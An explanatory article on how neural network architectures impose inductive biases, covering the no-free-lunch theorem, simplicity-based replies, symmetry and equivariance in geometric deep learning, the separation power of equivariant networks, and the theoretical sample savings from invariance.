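# Inductive biases of neural architectures and whether abstractions can be learned independently of them

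## What is an inductive bias, and can anything be learned without one?

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning system prefer one generalisation to another. Every learning system needs one, because the examples it has seen do not determine what holds for the examples it has not seen. In an artificial neural network, part of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, which is the fixed plan of which operations the network performs, how they connect and which weights they share. The architecture therefore has some influence on the abstractions that the network learns. An abstraction is a many-to-one summary of inputs that keeps some distinctions and drops others. For example, the abstraction "cat" groups together millions of different photographs and drops details such as the colour of the sofa a cat is sitting on. Machine learning researchers have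 not settled how large the architecture's influence is, or whether networks of very different design end up with the same abstractions anyway. These questions have roots in the much older philosophical problem of induction.

### Networks and their architectures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object.

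Training is a search for good weights, usually starting from random values. An objective measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. An optimiser, usually a version of gradient descent, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The architecture fixes which functions are available, and each setting of the weights picks out one of them, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). A network's representation of an input consists of the vectors of internal activity that the input produces, from the first layer to the last.

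Six architectures come up often. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own weight. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) rate its bias about relations between inputs as very weak, since any input can interact with any other. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image, so each unit receives only a small patch and the same weights apply everywhere. Battaglia and colleagues note that this suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to vary together and the statistics are much the same across the image.

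A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory vector, its state, which it updates with the same weights at every step. Whatever it carries over from earlier steps has to fit into that vector. A state-space model also carries a state forward, but its core update is linear. The new state is one matrix times the old state plus another matrix times the current input. Because this update is linear, a computer can process all the steps of a long training sequence in parallel. In many recent versions, the matrices vary with the input.

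A graph network takes as input a set of nodes, such as atoms, and the edges between them, such as chemical bonds. Each node updates its vector from those of its neighbours by a rule that all nodes share, so the numbering of the nodes makes no difference. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses attention, in which each element of a sequence draws information from the others in proportion to a computed match between them. Attention alone does not use the order of the elements, so designers add information about position. Without it, swapping two elements only swaps their outputs, a property that *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists as permutation equivariance.

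### Where an inductive bias comes from

The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the training examples.

An inductive bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction bias removes functions from the set of candidates, so no amount of data can lead the learner to them, as when a learner can fit only straight lines. A preference bias keeps those functions in the set and ranks them, as when a learner fits a flexible curve with a penalty on its wiggles. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends the second approach, which it calls soft inductive bias. The learner starts with a flexible set of functions and has a mild preference for the simpler ones among those that fit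 the data.

Large networks depend heavily on a preference for some functions over others, as shown by a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that Sterkenburg and colleagues recount. The experimenters replaced the labels in a standard image set with random ones. Common network types still fitted the training set almost perfectly, although it contained nothing to learn. On the true labels, the same networks fitted equally well and also did well on new images. The architecture had evidently ruled out hardly any labelling of the training set, so something else in the set-up must have favoured functions that worked on new images over those that fitted the training set just as well but did not.

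*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a deep network's inductive bias to its initial weights, optimiser, training procedure, regularisation (penalties and similar devices against overfitting) and objective, as well as its architecture. The choice and encoding of the data are also sources of bias.

Initial weights can greatly affect how much data a network needs to learn a rule. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites a 2020 study by McCoy, Grant, Smolensky, Griffiths and Linzen that used meta-learning, a procedure that tunes the starting weights over many related tasks. A network with those starting weights could learn a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary random weights needed roughly 20,000.

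The optimiser contributes an inductive bias even in linear models. When a linear model has more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding a penalty on large weights to the objective has a similar effect. The encoding of the data also matters. Applying the same shuffle to the pixels of every image destroys no information, and a multilayer perceptron learns as well from the shuffled images as from the originals, but a convolutional network loses the benefit of its local patches.

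It is hard to measure how much of a trained network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, because all the sources of bias act at once. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided this problem by examining untrained networks with random weights. They found strong preferences that changed with the networks' components.

### The no-free-lunch theorem on three bits

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past observation logically implies anything about the next case. Wolpert (1996) made a version of this argument for machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a learner receives some labelled inputs and must label the rest. If its error is the share of wrong labels on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, then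 every learner has the same error, which for yes/no labels is one half. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, therefore has the same average error as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

A case with three bits is small enough to check by hand. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and a yes/no function gives each input one of two labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose the learner sees the labels of five inputs, as in the upper part of the table.

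| Input | Number of ones | Label seen | Prediction if only the number of ones matters | Prediction if the first bit does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | no | | |
| 001 | 1 | no | | |
| 010 | 1 | no | | |
| 011 | 2 | yes | | |
| 111 | 3 | yes | | |
| 100 | 1 | unseen | no | no |
| 101 | 2 | unseen | yes | no |
| 110 | 2 | unseen | yes | no |

Five known labels leave 2³ = 8 of the 256 functions, one for each way of labelling the last three inputs. Any rule for guessing those three labels will match one of the eight functions on all three guesses, three functions on two, three on one, and one on none. The rule is therefore correct on 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 of 24 guesses, exactly half. Using the five known labels more cleverly cannot help, because all eight functions produce the same five labels.

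In general, with n inputs, k possible labels and the labels of m inputs known, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the known labels. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that at any unseen input, each label is the value of exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions.

Next, assume that the label depends only on the number of ones in the input. There are four possible counts (zero, one, two and three), so only 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 functions satisfy the assumption. The five inputs in the table happen to cover all four counts, so the three remaining labels, which could not be inferred before, now follow without any extra examples. The input 100 must have the same label as 001, and 101 and 110 must have the same label as 011. An architecture could impose the same assumption. If a network's first operation adds up the three bits and passes on only the sum,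 the network cannot compute any function outside the 16.

The assumption is itself an abstraction, because it sorts the eight inputs into four classes by their number of ones and ignores the positions of those ones. (It is also a symmetry, since reordering the bits doesn't change the number of ones, and symmetry has the most developed theory of any kind of architectural bias.) The learner therefore had the abstraction that position is irrelevant before it saw any data, and the five examples only supplied one label per class.

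When the assumption is false, it can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the true rule is "yes if the second and third bits are both one", which agrees with all five labels in the table. The counting learner then gets 100 right but both 101 and 110 wrong. Its score of one out of three is worse than the average of one half. The training data don't reveal the problem, because the only two examples with the same count, 001 and 010, have the same label, as the assumption requires.

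A learner with a different abstraction, one that ignores the first bit, would have got everything right. Its assumption also sorts the inputs into four classes and leaves 16 functions, and the five examples cover all four classes. The two learners fit the data equally well and have equally strong biases, but they disagree about two of the three unseen inputs. Classical learning theory favours small sets of candidate functions because they are less likely to overfit, that is, to fit the training data much better than new data. But it offers no way to tell which small set contains a good answer. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line and a cubic that both pass through the same three observations.

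### Can experience supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises if the bias comes from earlier learning problems, and so ultimately from evolution. If each past problem counts as one example, predicting the next problem is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

A toy model of natural selection illustrates the proof. Every creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. Each day brings one input, and only creatures whose output equals the input survive. After three days with different inputs, every survivor has answered all three correctly. If the initial population contained all functions in equal proportion, one survivor in 19 answers a new input correctly on the fourth day, which is chance. Selection produces creatures that do better than chance on new inputs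 only if the initial population was uneven, for instance because simple mechanisms form more often than complicated ones. Evolution and earlier training can pass on and sharpen a bias, but they cannot create one from no bias at all.

### The reply from real data

Nothing can learn without an inductive bias. Whether each kind of problem needs its own bias is a separate question, and the no-free-lunch theorem does little to settle it because it gives equal weight to every target function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that seen labels carry no information about unseen ones, in other words that learning is impossible. They find no good reason for it in Wolpert's work. Without it, we are left with the weaker claim that any algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation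 where another algorithm does well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real datasets have patterns that most possible labellings lack. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are close to incompressible, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all labellings therefore consists almost entirely of patternless ones. To test real datasets, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compression programs and added up the compressed weights, the code and the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. The total was well below the length of the plain list of labels for two standard collections of small photographs and for most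 of the tables of data they tried.

If real problems share this compressibility, then one broad preference for simple patterns could serve many of them. To test this, researchers trained convolutional networks on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, which they turned into images by making each column a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the networks' built-in focus on local patterns does not help and may hurt. The networks still performed well, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of that performance. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple sequences.

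The same work argues against the common view that a person must inspect each problem and pick a suitable architecture. Suppose a program tries 100 million candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest error on 20,000 held-out examples. The chosen model's error on fresh data will exceed its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99 per cent. The search therefore needs little held-out data. However, the calculation does not guarantee that any candidate is good, and it assumes that the fresh data come from the same source as the held-out examples.

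The weak point of this reply is the word "simple". Sterkenburg and colleagues, who discuss the work of both Goldblum and Wilson, object that a description that is short in one language can be long in another. Classical theorems connect the richness of a whole set of functions to accuracy on new data, but these critics know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. They suspect that calling a function simple hides a substantive assumption about the world. The three-bit case supports them on a small scale, since "count the ones" and "ignore the first bit" are both short in English but give different answers. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the dependence on language and measure simplicity relative to all the programs and information a learner already has.

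The objection does not undermine the experimental finding. Labels in real datasets do compress, in ordinary programming languages and with existing networks, and this was not guaranteed. But the finding is about the datasets people have collected and the networks they have built, so it does not justify preferring simplicity everywhere. The architecture also still matters. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that a transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from running many algorithms that have short descriptions.

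### Three meanings of "separating" abstraction from architecture

If some bias is unavoidable, abstractions cannot be independent of every feature of the learner. They might still be independent of its architecture. People mean at least three different things by this.

The most modest is that the bias can be moved elsewhere. A plain multilayer perceptron has no counting step, but we can add to its training set every reordering of each labelled input, with the same label. The example 011 adds 101 and 110, and 001 adds 100. The network now trains on all eight inputs, with exactly the labels that the counting network would have inferred. The abstraction is now in the data instead of the architecture, much as meta-learning stored a bias about language in the starting weights, but a person or an earlier round of training still had to supply it.

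A stronger claim is that different architectures learn the same abstraction without anyone building it in. A perceptron, a recurrent network and a transformer, all trained on the same examples, might each develop a representation that tracks the number of ones and ignores their positions. Only experiments can settle whether this happens. If they did, it would suggest that the abstraction comes from the data, but it could also come from other things these networks usually share, such as the optimiser and the objective.

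The most ambitious claim is that the abstraction can be defined from the data distribution alone, without reference to a learner. Suppose the label is "yes" with a probability of 10, 30, 60 or 90 per cent when the input has zero, one, two or three ones, respectively. The coarsest summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label is then the number of ones. Without noise, it would be the label itself, which has two classes instead of four. The joint distribution of inputs and labels determines this summary, whether or not any network ever finds it. However, the summary depends on which variables count as input and which as label, and somebody has to choose those.

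## How does a symmetry built into a network decide what it can tell apart?

The counting network in the three-bit example cannot distinguish 001 from 100, because it begins by adding up the bits, which gives the same sum in any order. Geometric deep learning is a theory that derives whole architectures from transformations that should make no difference to a task, such as reordering the bits. It does this by working out which layers respect those transformations. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) modelled this approach on the Erlangen Programme, the mathematician Felix Klein's 1872 proposal to define each kind of geometry by the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Euclidean geometry, for example, studies lengths and angles, which stay the same when a figure moves or turns.

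### Groups, orbits and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, a transformation that undoes each one, and the result of carrying out any two in succession. For example, there are 16 strings of four bits, and their four positions can be arranged in a ring, with the last next to the first. A cyclic shift moves every bit the same number of places round the ring. The four shifts, by zero, one, two or three places, form a group. The 24 ways of reordering four positions (the permutations) form a larger group that contains the shifts.

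A group acts on a collection of objects if each transformation g in the group turns each object x into an object gx in the same collection, and applying h and then g gives the same result as applying the combined transformation gh. The same group can act on different kinds of objects, as rotations of the plane act on points, photographs and the grids of numbers inside a network.

The orbit of x is the set of all objects that the group can turn x into. Every transformation has an inverse, so anything that x can become can also turn back into x. Two orbits are therefore either identical or disjoint. The four-bit strings fall into six orbits under cyclic shifts and five under all permutations.

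| Number of ones | Orbits under cyclic shifts | Orbits under all permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0000} | {0000} |
| 1 | {0001, 0010, 0100, 1000} | the same four strings |
| 2 | {0011, 0110, 1100, 1001} and {0101, 1010} | all six strings together |
| 3 | {0111, 1110, 1101, 1011} | the same four strings |
| 4 | {1111} | {1111} |

The two groups differ only on strings with two ones. The ones are neighbours in 0011 but not in 0101. No shift changes whether they are neighbours, but swapping the second and third bits of 0011 produces 0101.

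A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. An invariant function has a single value on each orbit, because gx runs through the whole orbit of x as g runs through the group. Conversely, any function with a single value on each orbit is invariant, because x and gx share an orbit. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 yes/no functions on four bits, 2⁶ = 64 are invariant under shifts and 2⁵ = 32 under permutations.

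Choosing the group therefore determines, before the network sees any data, a set of distinctions that its output must lose. This is a restriction bias, and more training data cannot undo it. A permutation-invariant network can never learn to detect neighbouring ones, but if the task is to count ones, it has less to learn than any other network in the example.

### Equivariance and shared weights

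Most layers inside a network should not be invariant, because an invariant layer would discard information that a later layer may need. Equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), is a weaker requirement, under which transforming the input by g also transforms the output by g. For example, a program that marks the pixels belonging to a cat should be equivariant to shifts, so that if the cat moves ten pixels to the left, the marked area does too.

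An equivariant network can keep all its inputs distinct. For example, a layer that copies its input is equivariant to every group. But an equivariant network cannot break a symmetry that the input already has. Shifting 0101 cyclically by two places gives 0101 again, so the output of a shift-equivariant network must also stay the same when shifted by two places. The network therefore cannot mark one of the two ones without marking the other.

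Equivariance requires some of a linear layer's weights to be equal. A layer with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights, one weight W(i, j) for each pair of an output position i and an input position j. If the input shifts by one place, input j + 1 holds the bit that was at j, and output i + 1 must have the value that output i had before. For this to hold whatever the bits are, W(i + 1, j + 1) must equal W(i, j), counting round the ring. Each weight therefore depends only on the offset from j to i, which has four possible values. The rows of the weight matrix are (a, b, c, d), (d, a, b, c), (c, d, a, b) and (b, c, d, a). This is a convolution, the operation of a convolutional network, with a filter as wide as the ring. The reasoning also works in reverse, so a linear layer commutes with shifts if and only if it is a convolution.

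Permutations impose more equalities. A permutation can take any position to any other, so the four weights W(i, i) must be equal. It can also take any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so the remaining twelve weights must equal each other. That leaves two free weights, one for a position's own bit and one for every other bit. Equivalently, each output is a multiple of its own input plus a multiple of the sum of all the inputs.

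Both counts come from a single rule. The number of free weights is the number of orbits among the 16 pairs of positions.

| Group acting on the four positions | Transformations | Orbits among the 16 strings | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change only | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Cyclic shifts | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Cyclic shifts and mirror images | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| All permutations | 24 | 5 | 2 |

Adding mirror images to the shifts makes the weights for the left and right neighbours equal but leaves the six orbits unchanged, because the mirror image of a four-bit string is always one of its shifts. This fails for some longer strings. For example, no shift turns 001011 into its mirror image, 110100. Most layers also add a constant to each output. Without symmetry, these constants can all differ, but any group that can move each position to every other forces them to be equal.

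The number of weights a symmetry removes grows quickly with the size of the input. For greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, an unrestricted linear layer from image to image has 100 million weights. A layer that commutes with shifts in both directions, with opposite edges joined, has 10,000, and one that commutes with all permutations of the pixels has two, regardless of image size.

### The blueprint, step by step

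Bronstein and colleagues combine these parts into a general recipe they call the geometric deep learning blueprint. It has four components: a linear equivariant layer, a nonlinearity that acts on each position separately, local pooling, and an invariant output. A network can repeat the first three any number of times.

A small network for four-bit strings shows why the nonlinearity is necessary. Its linear layer adds each bit to its right-hand neighbour and subtracts one. This is a convolution with a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, plus a constant. The nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, and the invariant output is the sum over all positions. The example leaves out local pooling for now.

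| Input | After the linear layer | After the nonlinearity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The network counts neighbouring pairs of ones. Shifting the input from 0011 to 0110 shifts both intermediate rows by one place and leaves the total unchanged, while 0101 gets a different total. Without the nonlinearity, the totals for all three strings would be zero. More generally, Bronstein and colleagues show that a linear invariant function depends on its input only through the average of all the input's transformed versions. For photographs and shifts, such a function could use only the average colour.

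The nonlinearity preserves equivariance because it applies the same function at every position, so moving the values and then applying the function gives the same result as applying it first. Chains of equivariant layers are equivariant for the same reason.

Local pooling summarises neighbouring positions, which moves the computation to a coarser grid. Suppose the small network takes the larger number from positions one and two and the larger from positions three and four, then adds them. For 0111, the nonlinearity gives 0, 1, 1, 0, pooling gives 1, 1, and the total is 2. For 1110, the nonlinearity gives 1, 1, 0, 0, pooling gives 1, 0, and the total is 1. The two strings are shifts of each other, so the network is no longer invariant to every shift, only to shifts by two places. Real convolutional networks that pool this way have the same defect. The blueprint still includes local pooling,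 for reasons related to scale.

### Scale separation and stability to deformation

Exact symmetries do not cover most of the changes that a vision system ought to ignore. In a video of several objects moving in different directions, consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, but no single shift turns one frame into the next. The symmetry group cannot be extended to include only small distortions, because a series of them can add up to a large one. A network that ignored every small distortion exactly would have to ignore large ones too, so it could not tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, because a series of tiny changes can turn one into the other.

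Bronstein and colleagues therefore replace exact invariance with a bound. Let τ be a distortion and c(τ) a measure of how far it is from the nearest transformation in the group, so that c(τ) = 0 for an exact shift. A function f is stable if

‖f(τx) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖

for some constant C that does not depend on x. The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. For images, a common choice of c(τ) measures how much the displacement varies from point to point. A slight warp may then change the output slightly, and a severe warp may change it a lot.

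An exactly invariant function can fail this test badly. The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Shifting the signal changes the alignment of the waves but not their strengths, so the list of strengths is exactly invariant to shifts. But a slight stretch multiplies every frequency by a constant, which moves high frequencies a long way, and the relative change in the list can stay large however small the stretch is. Wavelets, which are short bursts of oscillation at many positions and scales, do better because their deviation from exact equivariance shrinks in proportion to the distortion. Convolutional networks resemble wavelets in this respect, since their filters are also local.

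Scale separation is the second assumption behind local pooling. It holds for a task if a coarse version of the input is enough to solve it, or more precisely if the target function f(x) is close to f′(Px), where P makes the input coarser and f′ works on the result. For example, a thumbnail is enough to recognise a beach. A network can then process fine detail in small neighbourhoods first and combine the results over larger distances later. Pooling reduces the number of layers needed to cover those distances. After five layers with filters three positions wide, each output depends on 11 input positions, or on 63 if the network drops every second position between layers.

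Neither assumption follows from symmetry. The four-weight layer on the ring already commutes with shifts. Keeping only the weights for nearby positions is an extra restriction, which the designer adds because of a belief about images. Bronstein and colleagues argue that symmetry and stability alone leave too many candidate functions when the input is large, and that scale separation makes learning feasible. They leave a full account of its statistical benefit to later work.

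### Familiar architectures as special cases

Convolutional networks apply the blueprint to a grid and the group of shifts, but it also works for other groups. In DNA, each letter on one strand faces its complement on the other (A faces T, and C faces G), and cells read the two strands in opposite directions. The sequence ACCCTGG therefore describes the same molecule as CCAGGGT. A network can respect this two-element symmetry by applying every filter in two versions, the original and its reversed complement. For three-dimensional medical scans, each filter can come in 24 versions, one for each rotation that maps a cube onto itself.

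Set networks take an unordered collection as input, such as the points a laser scanner records, and respect all permutations. The best known is Deep Sets, whose basic form is f(X) = φ(Σψ(x)). The network applies a learned function ψ to each element, sums the results, and applies a second learned function φ to the sum. On four-bit strings, the output of such a network can depend only on the number of ones.

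Graph networks also respect permutations, but their input includes the connections between nodes, so renumbering a molecule's atoms changes its list of bonds to match. They are local because each node takes information only from its neighbours. The network may weight the neighbours by fixed numbers or by numbers computed from the two nodes' contents (attention). The most general option, message passing, is to compute a vector for each connection.

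In attention without position codes, every element is a neighbour of every other. A transformer of this kind would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same pooled output. Position codes remove this symmetry. Attention also fits the blueprint only loosely, because its weights vary with the input, so it is not a linear layer with two free numbers.

The classification covers many designs but does not determine which is best for a task. Transformers with position codes have very little symmetry, yet Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) observe in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* that these models became the common choice across many types of data in the early 2020s, and that inductive biases matter most when data are scarce.

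### When the symmetry is wrong

Turning a 6 upside down produces a 9. A digit classifier built to be invariant to all rotations must therefore give both digits the same output, however many labelled examples it trains on. If sixes and nines are equally common, it will be wrong on half of them.

The right symmetry group depends on the purpose as well as the data. Bronstein and colleagues note that a pathologist can place a tissue sample under the microscope either way up, so a tissue classifier may treat mirror images as equivalent. A road sign classifier must tell them apart, because mirroring a sign can change its meaning. In both cases, a person supplied the knowledge of which differences matter.

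A designer who wants a digit classifier to tolerate slightly tilted writing cannot get this from a smaller group of rotations, because any group that contains a ten-degree tilt also contains eighteen of them in a row, which is half a turn. The designer can instead settle for approximate stability, keep the layers equivariant and let the output depend on orientation, or leave the architecture alone and train on tilted copies.

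### When a network merges more than its group requires

A network built for a group cannot tell apart inputs in the same orbit, and it may also fail to tell apart inputs in different orbits. In *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly which pairs of inputs a given equivariant architecture cannot distinguish, whatever its weights. Their results cover networks whose symmetries form a finite group that permutes positions and whose layers include added constants.

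What a convolutional network can tell apart depends partly on the width of its filters. In a network with one hidden layer and filters of width one, each position contributes a number that depends only on its own bit. The total then depends only on how many ones there are, so the network merges 0011 and 0101 although no shift connects them. Filters of width two can separate all six orbits of four-bit strings, because each position now responds to a pair of neighbouring bits, but they cannot separate all orbits of six-bit strings. The strings 000101 and 001001 each contain two neighbouring pairs of type 00, two of type 01 and two of type 10, so a single layer with filters of width two gives them equal totals. Filters of width three can separate them, since 101 occurs only in the first. Pacini and colleagues prove that any inputs such a network can separate remain separable when its filters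 are widened.

Any continuous nonlinearity that is not a polynomial separates as many inputs as any other. Adding layers of the same type helps only up to a certain depth, and running more copies of a layer in parallel doesn't change what the network can separate. A hidden layer with one position for every transformation in the group guarantees that the network merges two inputs only if they share an orbit. For cyclic shifts of a ring of n positions, this layer needs only n positions, but for permutations of ten elements it would need 3,628,800.

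Message passing avoids that computation, but it can fail to tell different graphs apart. Suppose one graph has six nodes joined into a hexagon, and another has six nodes joined into two separate triangles. Each graph has six connections, and every node has exactly two neighbours. No renumbering turns one graph into the other, since only the hexagon is connected, so they lie in different orbits. If all nodes start with the same vector, then in the first round every node in both graphs combines its own vector with two identical ones, and all twelve nodes get the same new vector. The same thing happens in every later round. Both graphs therefore end up as six copies of one vector, and no way of pooling those copies can distinguish the graphs.

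The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a 1960s procedure for checking whether two graphs could be identical, has the same limit. It gives all nodes the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colours, they are different graphs, but if the collections match, the graphs may still differ.

A network can tell the two triangles from the hexagon if it stores a number for every ordered triple of nodes. For the triple (i, j, k), it can add up the three possible connections i–j, j–k and k–i (one if present, zero if not), subtract two, and replace negative results with zero. The result is one for a triangle and zero otherwise. Each triangle appears in six orders, so the total is 12 for the two triangles and zero for the hexagon. Invariant graph networks work this way with groups of a fixed size,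 and Pacini and colleagues show that they separate as many graphs as a stronger version of the colouring test that works on groups of the same size. Storing these numbers takes a lot of memory, because a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered triples.

A network that can tell two inputs apart may still be unable to compute some functions that treat them differently. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, cite pairs of shallow invariant architectures that separate the same inputs but can approximate different functions. They prove that if ordinary fully connected layers are added after the invariant step, the network can approximate every continuous function that gives the same output for inputs the architecture cannot tell apart.

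For equivariant networks, the test must be applied to each output separately. The two-weight layer on four bits can copy its input, so its four outputs together separate all 16 strings. Its first output, however, can depend only on the first bit and the number of ones among the other three, so it can separate the strings into at most 2 × 4 = 8 classes. The layer therefore cannot compute a target whose first output depends on the order of the other three bits, and testing the outputs together would miss this. The 2025 work proves that sufficiently deep equivariant networks can approximate every continuous equivariant function that passes the stricter, output-by-output test.

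### Abstractions that no useful symmetry supplies

The abstraction "at least two ones" on four-bit strings puts 0011 and 0111 in the same class, although no rearrangement of positions can turn one into the other. A permutation-invariant network can still learn it. The architecture reduces the 16 strings to five orbits, and training then reduces the five orbits to two classes. With photographs, training has to do much more of the grouping. Shift invariance groups a picture of a cat only with shifted copies of the same picture, so training has to group different cats together, including sleeping cats with jumping ones.

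Formally, every abstraction that sorts inputs into classes has a matching symmetry group. The group consists of all permutations that keep each input within its class, and its orbits are the classes. For any two photographs of cats, the group for "cat" includes a permutation that swaps them and leaves all other images alone. Specifying this group requires already knowing which photographs show cats, so it does not help in designing a network. Symmetries are useful in design when they are known in advance and act simply on positions, coordinates or labels, but these account for only part of what a trained classifier ignores.

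Many computations also discard information by design. A program that looks for the shortest route compares routes of lengths three and five and keeps the three, and the five cannot be recovered from the result. Such steps do not fit into the theory, because every transformation in a group has an inverse.

### The proposed extension by category theory

In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) propose handling such cases by replacing groups with category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for following one arrow by another. A group is a category with a single object in which every arrow has an inverse, and they drop both restrictions.

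Equivariance requires two routes to give the same result: transforming the input and then applying the network, or applying the network and then transforming the output. The same requirement makes sense for operations that are not symmetries, such as adding an element to the front of a list. Suppose f summarises lists. The requirement becomes a pair of equations,

f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

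where h is the first element, t is the rest of the list, r₀ is a starting value and r₁ is an update rule. Once r₀ and r₁ are fixed, exactly one function f satisfies both equations. It works through the list one element at a time and carries a summary along, which is what a simple recurrent network does with its state.

"At least two ones" fits this pattern, with r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = min(h + s, 2). For 0011, read from the right, the summary goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and then stays at 2. For 0111 it also ends at 2. The update loses information, which no group transformation can do, but the equations still constrain which lists can share a summary. If two lists have the same summary, they must still have the same summary after the same element is added to the front of both. The summary needs three values because a yes/no summary would break this rule. The one-element lists 0 and 1 are both "no",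 but adding a one to the front of each makes only the second a "yes".

Gavranović and colleagues show that the equivariant layers of geometric deep learning are a special case of their framework. They also derive recurrent networks from lists and tree-processing networks from an analogous pair of equations, and they formally describe weight sharing as copying one set of weights into several places. This description covers whole networks, including nonlinearities, whereas the older theory mostly analyses one linear layer at a time and does not explain the choice of nonlinearity.

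These results re-derive architectures that engineers already had. The case for the framework rests on such derivations, and no experiment shows that a network designed with it learns faster or makes fewer mistakes. A designer must also choose a suitable category, just as the older theory requires choosing a group. Gavranović and colleagues hope for networks that can produce only well-formed programs or verifiably correct arguments, but they present these as directions for future research.

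## Does built-in symmetry still help when data and compute are plentiful?

A network with a built-in symmetry does not have to learn it from examples, which is a clear advantage when examples are scarce. When examples are plentiful, a network without the built-in symmetry may learn it anyway, and may also be simpler and faster to run. For some simple models, statistical theory gives the exact reduction in the number of examples needed. For large networks, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on molecules, and the results conflict.

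### What invariance saves in theory

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the saving for linear regression. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise of variance σ², and a group of transformations leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A learner fits the d weights to n examples by least squares, then averages the fitted function over the group, which makes it invariant. If n > d + 1, the averaging lowers the expected squared error on new inputs by

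σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here dim A is the number of independent ways of varying the weights that the symmetry rules out. If the group contains all permutations of the inputs, an invariant function must give every input the same weight, which leaves one free number, so dim A = d − 1. If the group only flips the sign of one input, that input's weight must be zero, so dim A = 1. With 100 inputs and 201 examples, the permutation symmetry reduces the error by 0.99σ² and the sign flip reduces it by 0.01σ². The formula assumes independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, noise unrelated to the inputs, and a target that is exactly linear and exactly invariant.

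With 10,101 examples, the permutation symmetry reduces the error by only 0.0099σ². The error of ordinary least squares, excluding label noise, is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which shrinks at the same rate as this reduction, so the symmetry removes 99 per cent of that error however many examples there are. Whether such a small reduction matters depends on how much accuracy the task needs.

Other results cover curved functions, for kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples and which resemble very wide networks in some conditions. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that the best achievable error is proportional to

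(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s is the smoothness of the target, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. A finite group divides V by the number of its transformations, so in a group of 24 rotations each example is worth 24. A continuous group, such as all rotations, can also lower d. That raises the exponent, so the advantage grows with the number of examples.

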